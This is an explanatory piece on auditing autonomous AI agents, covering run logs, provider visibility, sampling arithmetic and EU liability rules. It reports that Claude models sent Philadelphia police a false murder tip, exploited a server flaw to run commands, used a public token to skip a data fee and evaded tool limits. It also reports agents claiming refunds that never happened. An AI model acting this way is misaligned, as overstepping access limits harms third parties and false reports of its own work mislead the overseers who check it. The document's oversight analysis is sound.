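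If a summary made during compaction dropped the rule against paying without approval, the full history will still show that the agent received the rule. Only the shortened context will show that the model no longer had it when it acted. A useful record therefore includes what the model received in each call as well as the run's full history. It should also include notes from earlier sessions, since a wrong note can lead the agent to approve a wrong price.

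Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a record, because it may take a different route and the inbox will have changed.

### The log and the agent's own account

An agent usually ends a run with a message about what it did. The model writes this message, and as the airline and retail tests showed, an agent may report a refund that isn't in the database. The harness can also log every tool request and result. This log is a different kind of evidence because ordinary code writes it.

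If the invoice agent writes "I confirmed the higher price with purchasing", the log should contain an email search and a message from a colleague. If it contains neither, the auditor has no reason to believe the sentence. The agent's account isn't proof, but it is still useful as a guide to a long log.

A log entry such as `python3 setup.py` is of little use without a copy of the script. If the agent can run commands on the machine that stores the log, it could alter or delete entries, so the harness should write the log somewhere the agent can't reach. Even a complete log of actions doesn't show why the model chose them.

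### Why the model's provider may see only fragments

The company that runs the model receives every call to it, but often can't reconstruct a run from those calls. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic couldn't link the tool requests it sampled from other companies' software into sessions.

Each call reaches the provider as a separate request. The provider could try to match calls by their text, because in a simple loop each call begins with a copy of the previous one. But matching gets much harder after compaction, or when an agent hands work to a second agent with a fresh context. If the second agent uses another company's model, the first provider never receives its calls. Customers could attach a run number to every request, though privacy rules might still stop the provider from reading the contents.

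Even if a provider linked all the calls in a run, it would see only what the model received and produced. It would see a request to pay €5,040 and a result that reads "done", but not whether the money left the bank. It also might not be able to tell whether a person or a timer started the run. A provider that hosts the whole agent can see much more. Otherwise, only the organisation that runs the harness is in a position to keep a full record.

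### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic ran an unattended agent on public websites. The agent used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report, the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and named the street, though the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 pm on 18 July.

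The instructions had banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. A reviewer who compared the run with that list might have found no clear breach, although anyone who read the tip would have seen the problem at once. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible given the task, but it is an interpretation of the log, and the company says further analysis may change its view.

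Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and met them the next day. A note in Anthropic's report gives the notification date as 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

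Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers hadn't noticed the tip before the company called. When they then searched the site's records, they found it marked as spam and never forwarded. The harm was small because a spam filter on a third party's website happened to catch the tip, not because of Anthropic's supervision of the agent.

#### The other cases, and what the company changed

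The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). The report groups them into four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade the limits of a page-fetching tool.

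Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's scientific tool. The model discovered that one of the university's scripts would send back any requested file, including the script's own code. It found a flaw in that code and used it to run commands. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. This happened during a researcher's statistics project, so these problems weren't confined to automated tests.

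Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction blocked the model. Better training against persistence might therefore do little to prevent another such tip, but a rule in code that blocked form submissions would have stopped this one.

The company shut down the testing process behind the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. New tools blocked every known case when Anthropic tried them. That is a sensible first test, but tools built after an incident should catch that incident, and it is harder to catch kinds of behaviour that nobody has listed yet.

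Almost everything known about these cases comes from the company that caused them. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

### Searching for incidents after the fact

Anthropic had already spent the summer searching old runs for more serious incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of runs) from security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems.

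That search left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Investigators need a complete list of runs before they work on better ways to search them.

The company then searched much more widely. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which people could hardly have done, since a full-time reader spending one minute on each would need about 85 years. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

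Anthropic published that result on 9 September, and the false tip came to light 19 days later. The two are consistent, since the company considers the tip much less severe. But a search that finds no break-ins doesn't rule out other actions the agents' owners would object to.

A live check has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It looks for models that try to escape a test environment or that unexpectedly gain internet access. The agent in Philadelphia was meant to have internet access, so this classifier, as described, would probably not have blocked the tip.

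### Reading every run, a sample, or only the flagged ones

The accounts department has an easier job, with about 200 runs a month. If each record takes five minutes to read, reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours, while reviewing a random tenth of them takes less than two hours.

How well a sample works depends on how often the fault occurs. If reviewers read a share *q* of runs and *m* runs are faulty, the chance that they read at least one faulty run is about

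1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If a wrong note about prices affects 20 invoices a month, a 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them that month. If the note affects only one invoice a month, the chance is 10%, and the department will wait ten months on average to see the fault.

Flags can be much faster, because code can pick out every run in which the bank details changed, the payment differed from the order, or the agent used a tool for the first time, and the clerk can read those runs the same morning. However, flags catch only what somebody thought to look for. Before July, few people would have written a flag for an agent giving evidence in a murder case, though a flag for any submitted form would have caught it.

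A random sample of the unflagged runs measures what the flags miss. If the clerk reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, the true fault rate is probably below 1%. (With no faults in *n* cases, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.) At 20 runs a month, reading 300 takes 15 months. A fault that occurs once in a million runs is too rare to find in any sample a person could read, so only code or another model can search for it.

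For the invoice agent, it seems best to read every run with an unusual payment and a small random sample of the rest. This has to happen soon after each run, because if a fault goes unnoticed for 72 days, as the tip did, the agent processes about 480 more invoices.

### Loosening review by count

Reviewers can change how much they check over time. If an AI can prescribe a few acne creams, for example, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

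The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what each stage can establish. A hundred decisions without an error would suggest an error rate below about 3%, and 500 would suggest one below 0.6%. This assumes that the physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

Those assumptions are fairly reasonable for acne creams, because each case is a single decision with only a few options. A physician can judge the decision from the patient's details, and a patient can stop using a cream. The assumptions fit long runs less well, because an agent may take many actions before anyone reviews the first, and two runs from the same trigger may have little in common. If one invoice in 200 comes with new bank details, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 invoices include no such invoice, so the agent could pass that stage perfectly without handling the case that matters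 most.

An accounts department could still use the idea if it counted each kind of action separately. After a hundred correct payment requests to known accounts, it could review more lightly only requests of that kind. It would also make sense to restart the count whenever the model or its instructions change, since the old results came from what is effectively a different agent.

### Who answers for the result

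In Philadelphia, it was clear who was responsible because Anthropic made the model, ran the agent and set up the process that started it. Usually these roles are split among an employee who writes the trigger, an organisation that deploys the agent, and one or more companies that developed it.

An organisation also can't control everything its agent touches. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into those that one organisation governs entirely, those where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. In each successive category, more of the useful controls belong to somebody else, as the spam filter did. An organisation's lack of control over what happens outside does not by itself remove its responsibility for sending the agent there.

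Three sets of rules assign that responsibility differently. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider", which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and on the "deployer", which uses it. For high-risk uses, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding its output or stopping it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action.

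The Act originally scheduled these duties for 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with explicit consent. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

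Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access in advance, divide responsibility clearly among the people and companies involved, and choose when a person must approve an action. It also warns that people tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while.

### A loan refused at night

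Suppose someone applies to a bank for an €8,000 loan. The application file arrives at 11 pm and starts an agent, which reads it, requests a credit report, works out what the applicant can afford and emails a refusal four minutes later.

This case closely matches an example in the GDPR's preamble, the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The bank may argue that automation is necessary for the contract, which is debatable when a person could have read the file in the morning. Even if the argument succeeds, the applicant can give their own view, contest the refusal and demand that a person look at the case.

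Having a clerk click "confirm" on 60 refusals at nine o'clock might not change this. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and come from somebody able to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank whose clerks nearly always accept the agent's recommendation could face a similar argument, though the score in that case came from an outside company.

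The bank also has to explain the decision, and for that it needs the record. In February 2025, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. With a fixed workflow, one description might cover every applicant, but an agent may have searched further for one applicant than for another, so the bank needs the log of that run. The GDPR also tightly restricts automated decisions based on health data, so if the file mentioned an illness, the bank has to be able to tell from the log whether the agent used it. An explanation that the model writes afterwards wouldn't be enough to establish this.

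The AI Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If a software company sold the agent for this purpose, that company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank built the agent itself on a general-purpose model, the bank is both. A lending manager might also connect an ordinary office agent to the applications folder, and may think of this as just writing a trigger. But it gives a general tool a high-risk purpose, so the bank can become the agent's provider under Article 25 and take on all of a provider's design and documentation duties.

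That manager may have to answer to the bank, but the applicant's claim under the GDPR is against the bank. The bank may have a claim against a developer whose product didn't work as described, depending on their contract. The maker of the underlying model has separate duties under the AI Act, including giving information to companies that build on the model, but it may never learn that anybody used the model to refuse a loan.

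Both EU laws protect individuals here, so a small company refused the same €8,000 would generally have no equivalent right to human review. For individual applicants, the bank could let the agent prepare the file overnight and hold every proposed refusal for a loan officer with the time and authority to disagree. This would delay most applicants by only a few hours.
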